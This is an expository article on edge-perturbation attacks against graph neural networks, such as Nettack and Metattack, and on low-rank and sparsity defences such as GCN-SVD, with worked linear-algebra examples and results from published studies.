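# Low rank and sparsity as a basis for robustness in graph neural networks

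## Graph neural networks and attacks on their edges

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that follow one another or atoms that share bonds. Its prediction about an item depends on both the item and those connected to it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes these models as the standard choice for relational data, with established uses in recommendation, molecular modelling, traffic forecasting and power systems.

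Because a graph neural network depends on the connections between items, an attacker can change its predictions by adding or deleting a few of them, sometimes even for items whose own connections stayed the same. One family of defences uses two properties of real networks. These networks are sparse, meaning that most possible connections are absent, and close to low-rank, meaning that a small number of groups accounts for much of the pattern among the connections that exist. The best-known attacks disturb these properties, so a defender can try to undo an attack by restoring them.

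### Classifying nodes with a graph convolutional network

The network is a graph, which is a set of $N$ nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Its adjacency matrix $A$ is a square table with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. Edges here have no direction, so an edge between $i$ and $j$ also puts a 1 in row $j$ and column $i$. Each node also has a list of numbers, called its features, which forms one row of a second matrix $X$. If a node is a scientific paper, its features typically record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper.

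In node classification, someone has labelled a few nodes with their classes and the model has to supply the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN) for this task and trained it with only 20 labelled nodes per class. On Cora, a citation network with seven classes, that makes 140 labels for 2,708 papers. The model does see the features and edges of every node during training; only the remaining labels are missing. With two layers, the usual number, the GCN is

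$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ connects each node to itself, so that its own features are included. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's degree (its number of neighbours) plus one. Dividing by the square roots of these counts turns a sum over neighbours into something close to an average and keeps the values stable as layers are added. So $\hat{A}X$ blends every node's features with those of its neighbours, the learned weights $W^{(0)}$ recombine the result, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second layer blends and recombines again, and softmax turns the result into one probability per class. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the labelled nodes. For given weights, a node's prediction depends only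 on what lies within two steps of it.

The blending improves accuracy considerably. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for a two-layer network that ignored the graph.

It is also easy to disturb. Take three nodes with one feature each. Nodes 1 and 2 have the value 1 and belong to one class; node 3 has the value −1 and belongs to another. At first the only edge joins nodes 1 and 2, and node 1's blended value is $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 1=1$. Now an attacker adds an edge between nodes 1 and 3. Node 1's weight on itself drops to $\tfrac13$ and each neighbour gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{3\cdot 2}\approx 0.41$, which gives

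$$\tfrac13\cdot 1 + 0.41\cdot 1 + 0.41\cdot(-1) \approx 0.33.$$

One edge has removed two thirds of the signal for the correct class. It also affects node 2, even though the attacker didn't change that node's edges. After a second round of blending (leaving out weights and ReLU), node 2's value is 0.59 instead of 1, because its only neighbour now has a weaker signal.

### The benchmark graphs

Research on attacks and defences relies heavily on four graphs. The sizes below come from *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) and are for each graph's largest connected component, the largest set of nodes in which a path links every pair. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

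| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node | Average neighbours | Share of possible edges present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 1,433 | 4.1 | 0.16% |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 3,703 | 3.5 | 0.16% |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 | none | 27.4 | 2.2% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 4.5 | 0.02% |

Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks, and Polblogs is a network of links between political blogs from around the 2004 US election. Polblogs has no node features, so Jin and colleagues use the identity matrix for $X$, which only distinguishes the nodes from one another.

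The last column shows how sparse these graphs are. A paper cites a limited number of others, however large the literature, so the number of edges grows roughly with the number of nodes, while the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Pubmed has about eight times as many nodes as Cora but nearly the same average number of neighbours, so a correspondingly smaller share of its possible edges exist.

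### Rank, singular values and two norms

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows of which none is a combination of the others. Consider

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

$P$ has rank 1 because its second row repeats its first; $Q$ and $R$ have rank 2. $P$ has no zeros despite its lower rank, and $Q$ has full rank even though half its entries are zero. Low rank and sparsity are therefore separate properties, and a method that enforces one does not necessarily produce the other.

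Any matrix splits into a sum of rank-one patterns, each scaled by a non-negative number, its singular value. For $R$ the singular values are 3 and 1:

$$R = 3\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Patterns with large singular values are the leading components, and those with small singular values are the trailing components. Keeping only the leading component of $R$ gives a low-rank approximation with 1.5 in every entry, which differs from $R$ by 0.5 in each entry.

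The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, $\|S\|_*=\sum_i\sigma_i$. It is 4 for $R$, and 2 for both $P$ (singular values 2 and 0) and $Q$ (1 and 1). The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, $\|S\|_1=\sum_{ij}|S_{ij}|$, which is 6 for $R$, 4 for $P$ and 2 for $Q$. These norms are used in place of the rank and the number of non-zero entries, which jump between whole numbers and so give an optimisation procedure no gradient to follow. The norms change gradually, and minimising them pushes a matrix towards low rank and towards sparsity respectively.

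Jin and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute the approximately low rank of real graphs to the tendency of nodes to form communities, whose members connect to mostly the same nodes. As an idealised example, suppose that 200 people fall into two groups of 100, and that everyone knows everyone in their own group and nobody in the other. Any two rows of $A$ from the same group are then almost identical. The singular values of $A$ are 99 (twice) and 1 (198 times). The matrix has full rank, 200, but it is approximately low-rank because its two leading components account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

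Real communities are much less complete than the two cliques. Papers in Cora have four neighbours on average, while its classes average about 355 members, so a handful of components will fit the graph much less well than they fit the cliques. The claim about rank is therefore less certain than the claim about sparsity and needs to be checked for each graph.

### What the attacker may change, and when

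An attack on the graph's structure flips entries of $A$, which adds or deletes edges. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual terms. In a targeted attack, which the paper calls local, the attacker tries to have one chosen node misclassified, while in a global attack the attacker tries to lower accuracy across all the test nodes. A budget $\Delta$ limits the attacker to changing $\Delta$ edges, or $\|\tilde{A}-A\|_0\le 2\Delta$, where $\tilde{A}$ is the altered matrix and the norm counts changed entries (two per edge). For global attacks the budget is usually a share of the existing edges; 5% of Cora is 253 edges.

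Timing matters too. In an evasion attack the model has finished training on the clean graph, its weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the graph afterwards. In a poisoning attack the change comes before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. That gives the attacker two nested problems:

$$\max_{\tilde{A}}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{A},X),y\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta}(\tilde{A},X),y\right).$$

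Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ holds the labels, and the two $\ell$ terms measure the error that the attacker wants to raise and the error that training lowers. Each candidate graph $\tilde{A}$ leads to different trained weights $\theta^*$, which the attacker has to anticipate. Evasion is easier for the attacker because the weights are already fixed. Poisoning is the more natural threat for the task described above, because the unlabeled nodes are already in the graph during training.

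Attackers also differ in what they know. Many experiments use transfer attacks, which are computed on an undefended GCN and then applied to another model. Adaptive attacks are designed against the particular defence.

An attacker cannot try every combination of edges. Cora has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes, and the number of ways to choose 253 of them has more than a thousand digits. Attack algorithms therefore use shortcuts to choose which edges to change.

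### Nettack, Metattack and projected gradient descent

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, built Nettack to make a GCN misclassify one chosen node $v_0$. The attack works on a simplified stand-in, a GCN without ReLU, whose two layers collapse into $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$. The weights $W$ come from training on the clean graph. For every permitted flip, Nettack computes the resulting score

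$$\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c}-[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}},$$

the lead of the best wrong class over the original class $c_{\text{old}}$. It makes the flip with the highest score, recomputes, and repeats until the budget runs out. The search is greedy, in that it never revises an earlier choice, and it is fast because each affected entry of $\hat{A}^2$ takes only constant time to update. A statistical test rules out flips that would visibly change the distribution of degrees in the graph. Nettack can also alter node features, under a rule about which features plausibly occur together.

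On Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges that is distinct from the Cora in the table, Nettack reduced the accuracy of a GCN retrained on the altered graph from 90% to 1% on the target nodes. Accuracy fell to 67% when the attack could act only through five of the target's neighbours, and to 61% when the target was joined to random nodes of other classes. The budget was generous, though. It equalled the target's degree plus two, so a node with four neighbours could gain six false ones. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes Nettack among the attacks it compares.

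Global poisoning was the next step. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, tackled the nested problem directly with the attack now known as Metattack, which treats the entries of $A$ as settings to tune, much as an engineer tunes a learning rate. It trains the simplified GCN for 100 steps and then traces derivatives back through all of them, to find how the final error would respond to a small change in each entry. The weights $\theta_t$ at every step depend on the graph, so their derivatives accumulate along the way:

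$$\nabla_A\theta_{t+1}=\nabla_A\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_A\nabla_{\theta_t}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}},$$

with $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ the training error. Metattack reverses the sign of the result for pairs that already have an edge, since deletion is the only change available there. It flips the highest-scoring permitted pair, trains again from fresh random weights, and continues until it has spent the budget. The attacker does not know the labels of the unlabelled nodes, so the strongest variant, Meta-Self, first predicts them and then maximises the error against its own predictions.

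With 5% of edges changed, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer and from 6.4% to 22.5% on Polblogs. On Citeseer, this made the GCN worse than a classifier that ignores edges. Weights trained on the clean Cora-ML graph gave 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on a poisoned version with a quarter of its edges changed, while weights trained on the poisoned version did badly even on the clean graph. The attack works by corrupting the weights the network learns, so cleaning the graph after training would come too late. The technique has since spread to other tasks; *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies it to models that predict missing edges.

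The projected gradient descent attack in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives every pair of nodes a variable between 0 and 1, where 1 means a full flip. Instead of picking edges one at a time, it moves all the variables at once in the direction that most increases the model's error. This step usually pushes the total over the budget, so the projection subtracts the same amount from every variable and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, with the amount chosen so that the total equals the budget. With values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and a budget of one flip, it subtracts about 0.27 and leaves 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. After 200 rounds, the attack uses the variables as probabilities to draw 20 random sets of flips, and keeps the most damaging set within the budget.

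Against a GCN with fixed weights, Xu and colleagues raised the error on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0% by changing 5% of the edges. Metattack raised it to 22.7% in the same test, but Zügner and Günnemann had designed that attack for models that are retrained. When Xu and colleagues allowed retraining, a variant of their attack produced about the same error as Metattack (30.8% against 29.6% on Cora, 39.6% against 39.7% on Citeseer). Mujkanovic and colleagues later combined the two ideas by running projected gradient descent on Metattack's gradients, and found that this often beats the greedy version. They also note that the best fractional solution may lie far from any good set of whole edge flips, and that the projected method scales poorly because it needs a variable for every pair of nodes, which means 194 million for Pubmed.

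Zügner and Günnemann found that about 81% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML were edge insertions, and that insertions between nodes of different classes made up 71% of all changes. That pattern alone does not explain the damage. DICE, a simple baseline that uses all the true labels to delete random edges within classes and insert random edges between them, raised the GCN's error only to 18.0%. The inserted edges also did not stand out clearly in their endpoints' degrees, their centrality or the previous distance between their endpoints, apart from a slight tendency to join distant nodes with few neighbours. Zügner and Günnemann left open the question of what makes these edges so destructive.

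## Why attacks on edges disturb low rank and sparsity

A GCN combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so the easiest way to make it misclassify a node is usually to connect that node to one from another class. Such an edge tends to run between two communities, so the few patterns that account for most of the clean graph usually don't include it. Representing it takes additional patterns, which is partly why attacks on edges tend to raise the rank of the adjacency matrix. Harmless changes to the graph can also raise the rank.

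### Why attackers add more edges than they delete

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, explain the preference for adding edges with a simplified model in which a node takes the majority class of its neighbours. Suppose that $n_1$ neighbours belong to the node's own class and a smaller number $n_2$ to another, so that the confidence in the correct class is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. The attacker can add an edge of weight $\delta$ to a node of the other class, or weaken an existing edge to the node's own class by $\delta$. The confidence becomes, respectively,

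$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2+\delta}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{n_1-\delta}{n_1+n_2-\delta}.$$

For a very small $\delta$, the addition always does more damage, and gradient-based attacks such as Metattack rank candidate edge changes by the effect of very small changes. For a whole edge ($\delta=1$), the addition does more damage only if $n_1$ exceeds $n_2+1$. If a node has three neighbours of its own class and one of another, its confidence is 0.75. An addition lowers this to 0.60 and a deletion to 0.67. With two neighbours of its own class and one of another, both changes give 0.50. With four neighbours of its own class and no others, an addition lowers the confidence from 1 to 0.80, while a deletion leaves it at 1 because the remaining three neighbours still agree. Homophily makes neighbourhoods with only one class common.

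The model also explains which nodes attackers choose. One false edge halves the confidence for a node with a single neighbour, but lowers it only to 0.95 for a node with twenty neighbours that agree. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* that nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the strongest global attacks tend to pick nodes of below-average degree.

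The features of the nodes that an attack connects or disconnects matter, as well as their classes. Wu and colleagues describe a Nettack run against a node in Cora-ML with three neighbours. The attack could alter both features and edges, but it changed only edges. It deleted the edge to a fairly similar paper and added edges to two papers that had no words in common with the target. Their explanation is that a new edge shifts all of the target's aggregated features at once, whereas altering a feature shifts only one.

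Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, prove a version of the claim about classes. They assume a two-layer GNN without ReLU, and a graph where every node has the same share of same-class neighbours and the features are a noisy copy of the label. If the graph is homophilous, a single edge change can increase the error on a target node only if it adds a connection to another class or removes one within the class. The proof covers targeted evasion attacks. The converse doesn't hold, because adding a connection between classes need not do any damage.

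Mujkanovic and colleagues report that the strongest attacks they found, including those designed for a particular defence, mostly add edges for every model they tested. They conclude that insertion is stronger than deletion. A majority of insertions isn't enough to show this, because the attacker has far more insertions than deletions to choose from. Cora has roughly 600 possible insertions for each possible deletion, so the best insertion would probably do more damage than the best deletion even if typical ones did equal damage. Some attacks also restrict deletions. For example, Zügner and Günnemann don't allow Metattack to leave a node without neighbours.

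Adding edges makes a graph only slightly less sparse. If Metattack used the same mix of insertions and deletions on Cora as it did on Cora-ML, a 5% budget would add a net 156 edges. This would raise the share of possible edges that are present from 0.164% to 0.169%, and a 25% budget would raise it to 0.19%, so a defender would learn little from the number of edges. Sparsity matters more for individual nodes, because a false edge makes up a large part of the neighbourhood of a node with only three or four true edges.

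### One false edge between two groups

A small graph shows what a crossing edge does to the rank. Take eight nodes in two groups of four, with an edge between every pair in the same group and a self-loop on every node (a 1 on the diagonal of the matrix). If $J$ is the four-by-four matrix of ones, the adjacency matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}J&0\\0&J\end{pmatrix}.$$

It has only two different rows, so its rank is 2, and its singular values are 4 and 4 followed by six zeros.

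Now an attacker adds an edge between node 4, in the first group, and node 5, in the second. Rows 4 and 5 no longer match the others in their groups. The matrix now has four different rows, none a linear combination of the others, so its rank is 4.

The new singular values come from the eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $A$ is a list of numbers $u$, one per node, that $A$ only rescales, $Au=\lambda u$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For a symmetric matrix the singular values are the eigenvalues without their signs. Swapping the two groups leaves the attacked graph unchanged, so it is enough to look for eigenvectors that are equal on the two groups and for eigenvectors that have opposite signs on them. Each case reduces to a two-by-two matrix, in which one coordinate stands for a group's three untouched nodes and the other for the node with the false edge:

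$$\begin{pmatrix}3&\sqrt3\\\sqrt3&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}3&\sqrt3\\\sqrt3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their eigenvalues are $(5\pm\sqrt{13})/2$, or 4.30 and 0.70, and $(3\pm\sqrt{21})/2$, or 3.79 and −0.79. The singular values are therefore 4.30, 3.79, 0.79 and 0.70. As a check, their squares add up to 34, the number of ones in the attacked matrix, because the squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the sum of its squared entries.

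The leading values have changed by 8% and 5%, and two trailing values that were zero are now nonzero. But part of the false edge is also in the two leading components, so a low-rank approximation built from them still has 0.45 in the crossing edge's entry, instead of 1.

Other changes to the same graph give the following values.

| Change to the two-group graph | Non-zero singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm |
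|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Add the edge between nodes 4 and 5 | 4.30, 3.79, 0.79, 0.70 | 4 | 9.58 |
| Delete the edge between nodes 1 and 2 | 4, 3.56, 1, 0.56 | 4 | 9.12 |
| Join node 4 to the whole second group | 5.32, 3.35, 0.67 | 3 | 9.35 |
| Join every pair of nodes | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Deleting an edge inside a group raises the rank by 2, as the crossing edge does, but nodes 1 and 2 still have neighbours only from their own group, and a GCN would still classify them easily. Joining node 4 to all four nodes of the other group makes it much harder to classify than a single false edge does, yet raises the rank by only 1. If the attacker joins every pair of nodes, a GCN gives all eight the same blend of features and cannot tell them apart, but the rank is lower than that of the clean graph. Rank therefore measures departure from block structure, whether or not that departure harms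 the classifier.

### The singular values of attacked graphs

To see how Nettack changes real graphs, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, plotted the singular values of the adjacency matrix before and after an attack on one target node. They did the same for further attacks and for the feature matrix. The leading values stayed very close to the originals and the differences were mainly among the trailing ones, so they call Nettack a "high-rank" attack.

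"High-rank" refers only to where the changes appear in the ordered list of singular values. Nettack attacked each target directly, so all the changed entries of $A$ lie in the target's row and column. The difference between the original and attacked adjacency matrices therefore has a rank of at most 2, however many edges Nettack changes.

Their explanation is that an attack on a few nodes contributes less to the adjacency matrix than the graph's regular structure does. If Nettack changes $n$ edges of the target, the largest singular value of the difference matrix is $\sqrt n$. Nettack's budget for a node with four neighbours is six edges, which gives $\sqrt6\approx2.45$. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of the graph can then move by more than 2.45. That is a small change for a large singular value, but the same limit applies to every singular value, so it doesn't by itself show that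 the disturbance falls in the trailing components.

The plot also has a logarithmic axis, which makes changes of the same size far more visible among small values than among large ones. The evidence supports the claim that leading values change little in proportion to their size, but it is weaker support for the statement in the paper's abstract that Nettack affects only the trailing components.

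For Metattack, the main evidence is four plots that Jin and colleagues present as an illustrative example. The attack enlarged the singular values of the adjacency matrix $A$, and the rank rose quickly as the attack changed more edges. When Jin and colleagues then removed edges from the attacked graph, the rank fell faster if they removed edges that Metattack had inserted than if they removed original ones. The last plot compares the features of joined nodes and shows that Metattack tends to connect nodes whose features differ a lot. This is a separate property, since the singular values of $A$ don't depend on the features.

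The growth of the singular values is the least informative of these results. Each added edge increases the sum of the squared singular values by exactly 2, wherever it is placed, so an attack that mostly adds edges must make the singular values larger overall. The removal test is much better evidence because it uses one graph and varies only which edges are removed. It shows that Metattack's edges add more to the rank than the graph's original edges do.

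Jin and colleagues attribute this to edges between communities. The two-group graph shows how that could work, but real graphs are much less regular. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GARNET*, put the rank of the clean Cora graph about two orders of magnitude above 50. The rank cannot exceed the number of nodes, 2,485, so it must already be a large fraction of that maximum before any attack. Cora is therefore only approximately low-rank, with a long tail of smaller components behind the leading ones.

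The rank may also rise for a reason unrelated to communities. Two papers whose only link is to the same third paper have identical rows in $A$, and sparse graphs can contain many such pairs. Adding an edge to either paper makes the rows differ and can raise the rank, whatever community the new neighbour belongs to. Attacks that favour nodes with few neighbours would often have this effect. Jin and colleagues' plots don't separate the two causes.

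### When the leading components resist an edge change

A GCN multiplies the features by the normalised adjacency matrix rather than by $A$. *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, by Chang, Rong and colleagues, studies how changing an edge affects the eigenvalues of $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. These eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. If an eigenvalue is close to 1, joined nodes have similar values in its eigenvector, so the eigenvector varies slowly across the graph. Chang and colleagues call components with positive eigenvalues low-frequency and those with negative eigenvalues high-frequency.

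Ordering components by frequency differs from ordering them by singular value. A component with eigenvalue −0.9 is high-frequency, but its singular value is 0.9, so it counts as leading. The theory therefore applies only indirectly to the observations about trailing components.

According to Chang and colleagues' lemma, adding an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ changes the eigenvalue $\lambda$ of an eigenvector $u$ by

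$$\Delta\lambda=2u_iu_j-\lambda\,(u_i^2+u_j^2),$$

and deleting the edge changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The formula is a first-order estimate, which ignores the change in the eigenvector itself. It gives $-(u_i-u_j)^2$ at $\lambda=1$ and $(u_i+u_j)^2$ at $\lambda=-1$. A low-frequency component hardly moves if it has similar values at the two ends of the edge, and moves more the further apart those values are.

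Chang and colleagues compare a low-frequency component $b$ with a high-frequency component $a$. If

$$(a_i+a_j)^2>(b_i-b_j)^2,$$

then $b$ moves less than $a$ provided that their eigenvalues are close enough to 1 and −1. If the condition fails, an edge change can move the low-frequency component more. They also derive a robust interval, the range of $\lambda_b$ in which $b$ moves less than $a$:

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{d_b-d_a+c_a\lambda_a}{c_b}\right)<\lambda_b<\min\!\left(\frac{d_b+d_a-c_a\lambda_a}{c_b},\ 1\right),$$

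with $c_a=a_i^2+a_j^2$, $d_a=2a_ia_j$, and the same for $b$. The interval is the inequality $|\Delta\lambda_b|<\Delta\lambda_a$, rearranged.

Suppose, for example, that $a$ has the value 0.1 at both ends of the new edge and an eigenvalue of −0.5, so that its eigenvalue moves by 0.03. Suppose also that $b$ picks out one community, with the value 0.25 inside it and 0 outside. If the new edge is inside the community, the robust interval runs from 0.76 to 1, so the slowest-varying patterns are safe. If the edge leaves the community, the interval runs from 0 to 0.48, and the eigenvalue of a pattern $b$ with an eigenvalue near 1 now moves more than that of the high-frequency pattern $a$. Attackers prefer edges between communities, so the edges they add are the ones most likely to disturb the components that distinguish communities.

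The result is similar when the two-group graph is normalised. The crossing edge leaves one of the two leading eigenvalues at 1 and lowers the other, whose eigenvector separates the groups, from 1 to 0.91. Two eigenvalues that were zero become 0.15 and −0.16. The trailing components still change more than the leading ones, but the leading component that carries the class information changes too.

Chang and colleagues similarly conclude that low-frequency components are not inherently robust, and that keeping the leading ones, as GCN-SVD does, is less justified than the earlier observations suggested. One limitation of their result is that the interval differs from edge to edge, so a defender cannot compute it before knowing the attack, and their own defence has to learn during training how much weight to give each low-frequency component. For attacks with several edges, the proofs cover only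 additions or only deletions, while Metattack mixes the two. Chang and colleagues also take a small change in the eigenvalues as a sign of robust predictions, which they present as an intuition, but an eigenvector can change while its eigenvalue stays the same.

A more serious problem is that Chang and colleagues require as many eigenvectors as there are nodes, all non-negative and orthogonal to one another. Non-negative vectors are orthogonal only if no node has a positive value in two of them. Read literally, the assumption therefore forces each eigenvector to cover a single node, and the graph can have no edges between different nodes. Given the formula for $\Delta\lambda$, however, the comparison holds under the much weaker assumption that the high-frequency component doesn't have opposite signs at the two ends of the edge.

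### Random edges

All 16 possible crossing edges in the two-group graph give the same singular values by symmetry, so a random crossing edge disturbs the rank as much as one chosen by an attacker. Real graphs lack this symmetry, but there are good reasons to expect a similar result.

When a graph has many classes, most random edges cross between them. Zhu and colleagues note that if edges ignore the labels and the classes are of equal size, the expected share of edges within a class is one divided by the number of classes. With seven classes, as in Cora-ML, 86% of random edges would cross classes (somewhat fewer if the classes are unequal), which is close to the 88% that Zügner and Günnemann found among the edges Metattack inserted in Cora-ML. Communities are often smaller than classes, so a random edge within a class may well cross communities. On Polblogs, which has only two classes, about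 half of random edges would stay within a class, so the difference between random and deliberate insertions could be larger.

Chang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which filters that keep low frequencies were more stable than filters that keep high ones when edges were added or removed at random. They describe the same pattern for attacks. Jin and colleagues injected random edges but measured only classification accuracy, and their removal test compares Metattack's edges with the graph's original ones. Finding out whether a rise in rank is specific to attacks would require comparing Metattack's insertions with an equal number of random ones.

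An edge between classes can fail to fit the block structure without doing much harm to the classifier. The DICE baseline inserts only edges that cross classes, yet it does far less harm than Metattack. Some of this gap may come from DICE choosing at random between insertion and deletion, so that it inserts fewer edges than Metattack. A genuine citation between two fields can also fail to fit the block structure without doing much harm, and a defence that uses only the singular values cannot distinguish it from a false one.

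## Replacing the graph with a low-rank approximation

A defender who cannot tell genuine trailing components from false ones can still discard all of them. Entezari and colleagues proposed this as a defence against Nettack, and the method is now known as GCN-SVD. It takes the attacked adjacency matrix $A'$, computes its $r$ largest singular values with their vectors, rebuilds a matrix from those alone, and trains an ordinary GCN on the result:

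$$A'=\sum_{k}\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top,\qquad A'_r=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top.$$

No other matrix of rank $r$ is closer to $A'$, as measured by the sum of squared differences. But $A'$ represents the attacked graph, and the defender wants an approximation of the clean one.

Because $A'$ is symmetric, $A'_r$ also equals $A'P'$, where $P'$ projects onto the leading components. Row $i$ of $A'$ marks the neighbours of node $i$, so row $i$ of the approximation is the sum of those neighbours' rows in $P'$. When the GCN collects features for node $i$, each neighbour contributes its row of $P'X$, a smoothed version of its original features in $X$. A neighbour with almost no weight in the leading components contributes almost nothing, whether its edge is genuine or false.

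To choose $r$, Entezari and colleagues compare $\sigma_r$ with the largest singular value of Nettack's changes, which is $\sqrt{d+2}$ for a target with $d$ neighbours. They reason that truncation discards the attack if $\sigma_r$ is larger. They then fit a power law to the graph's degrees to estimate the share of nodes with degree at least $\sigma_r^2$. With $r=10$, this share is 0.13% on Citeseer, 0.19% on Cora-ML and 0.37% on Polblogs.

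The rule only sets an upper limit on $r$, since a smaller $r$ always gives a larger $\sigma_r$. The false edges also mix with the graph's own components, and part of each edge survives truncation. The rule doesn't account for this, because it treats the attack as a separate set of components that truncation either keeps or drops whole.

### How much of a false edge survives

Suppose that the clean matrix $A$ has rank exactly $r$ and that $P$ projects onto its components. The diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how heavily node $i$ weighs in them. Let $E$ be the matrix of a new edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, with a 1 in entries $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$. To first order, the best rank-$r$ approximation of $A+E$ is

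$$A+E-(I-P)\,E\,(I-P).$$

Truncation removes only the part of $E$ that lies outside the leading components on both sides. The rest survives because the leading vectors tilt slightly to accommodate it. If the clean graph has no edge between $i$ and $j$, the weight left in that entry is

$$1-(1-P_{ii})(1-P_{jj})-P_{ij}^2.$$

For two separate groups of $n$ nodes with self-loops, $P_{ii}=1/n$ for every node and $P_{ij}=0$ across groups, so the surviving weight is $2/n-1/n^2$. For $n=4$ this gives 0.44, close to the exact value of 0.45 found earlier for the eight-node graph. For $n=100$ it gives 0.02, and the exact calculation agrees to four decimal places.

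This makes the defence look better than it is, because the missing weight moves to other entries. In the eight-node graph, node 4 keeps a weight of 0.45 to node 5 and gains a weight of 0.18 to each of the other three nodes in that group, for a total of 1.00. The total is 1 to first order for any $n$. If the nodes in that group have similar features, a GCN gives node 4 nearly the same blend of features as on the attacked graph, so the approximation hardly protects node 4 in this idealised case.

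Any protection in practice must therefore come from how real graphs differ from neat blocks. The most likely source is that many nodes have very little weight in the leading components. This is often true of the sparsely connected nodes that attackers favour. A neighbour with little weight adds little to the blend, so the approximation suppresses false neighbours of this kind, but also genuine ones.

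Nodes with large weights in the leading components benefit least. As $P_{ii}$ approaches 1, $P_{ij}$ approaches 0 for every other node $j$, and the fraction of a false edge's weight that survives approaches 1. For example, a hub whose neighbours have no other edges has $P_{ii}=1$ if its components are among the leading ones, so a false edge from the hub to another part of the graph keeps its full weight.

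The values of $P_{ii}$ add up to $r$, so their average is $r/N$. On Cora, the approximation would keep about 0.8% of a false edge between two nodes with average $P_{ii}$ when $r=10$, and about 15% when $r=200$. These figures are rough because Cora is not exactly low-rank. The formula also requires the attack to be small compared with $\sigma_r$, since a larger attack can dominate a leading component.

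### Results against Nettack and a modified attack

Entezari and colleagues tested the defence on Citeseer, Cora-ML and Polblogs. In each of five random splits, they used 10% of the nodes for training and another 10% for validation. They attacked 40 of the remaining nodes: the 10 that the GCN classified correctly with the most confidence, the 10 that it classified correctly with the least, and 20 random ones. They used Nettack to attack each target directly, allowing changes to both edges and features, and trained every model on the attacked data. The table shows the percentage of targets that each model classified correctly, with $r=10$ for GCN-SVD.

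| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no attack | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| GCN-SVD, no attack | 80 | 76 | 84 |
| GCN, Nettack | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| GCN-SVD, Nettack | 64 | 59 | 62 |
| GCN, LowBlow | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| GCN-SVD, LowBlow | 31 | 35 | 38 |

(Elsewhere in the paper the figure for an undefended GCN under Nettack on Polblogs is 6%.)

The gain against Nettack is very large, but performance drops by 3 to 6 points when there is no attack. The approximation of the graph may not account for all of the gain, because Entezari and colleagues also replaced the feature matrix with a rank-10 approximation and did not test the two replacements separately. They approximated the features because Nettack had altered those too. Of the ranks they tried (5, 10, 15 and 50), 10 gave the best results on all three graphs.

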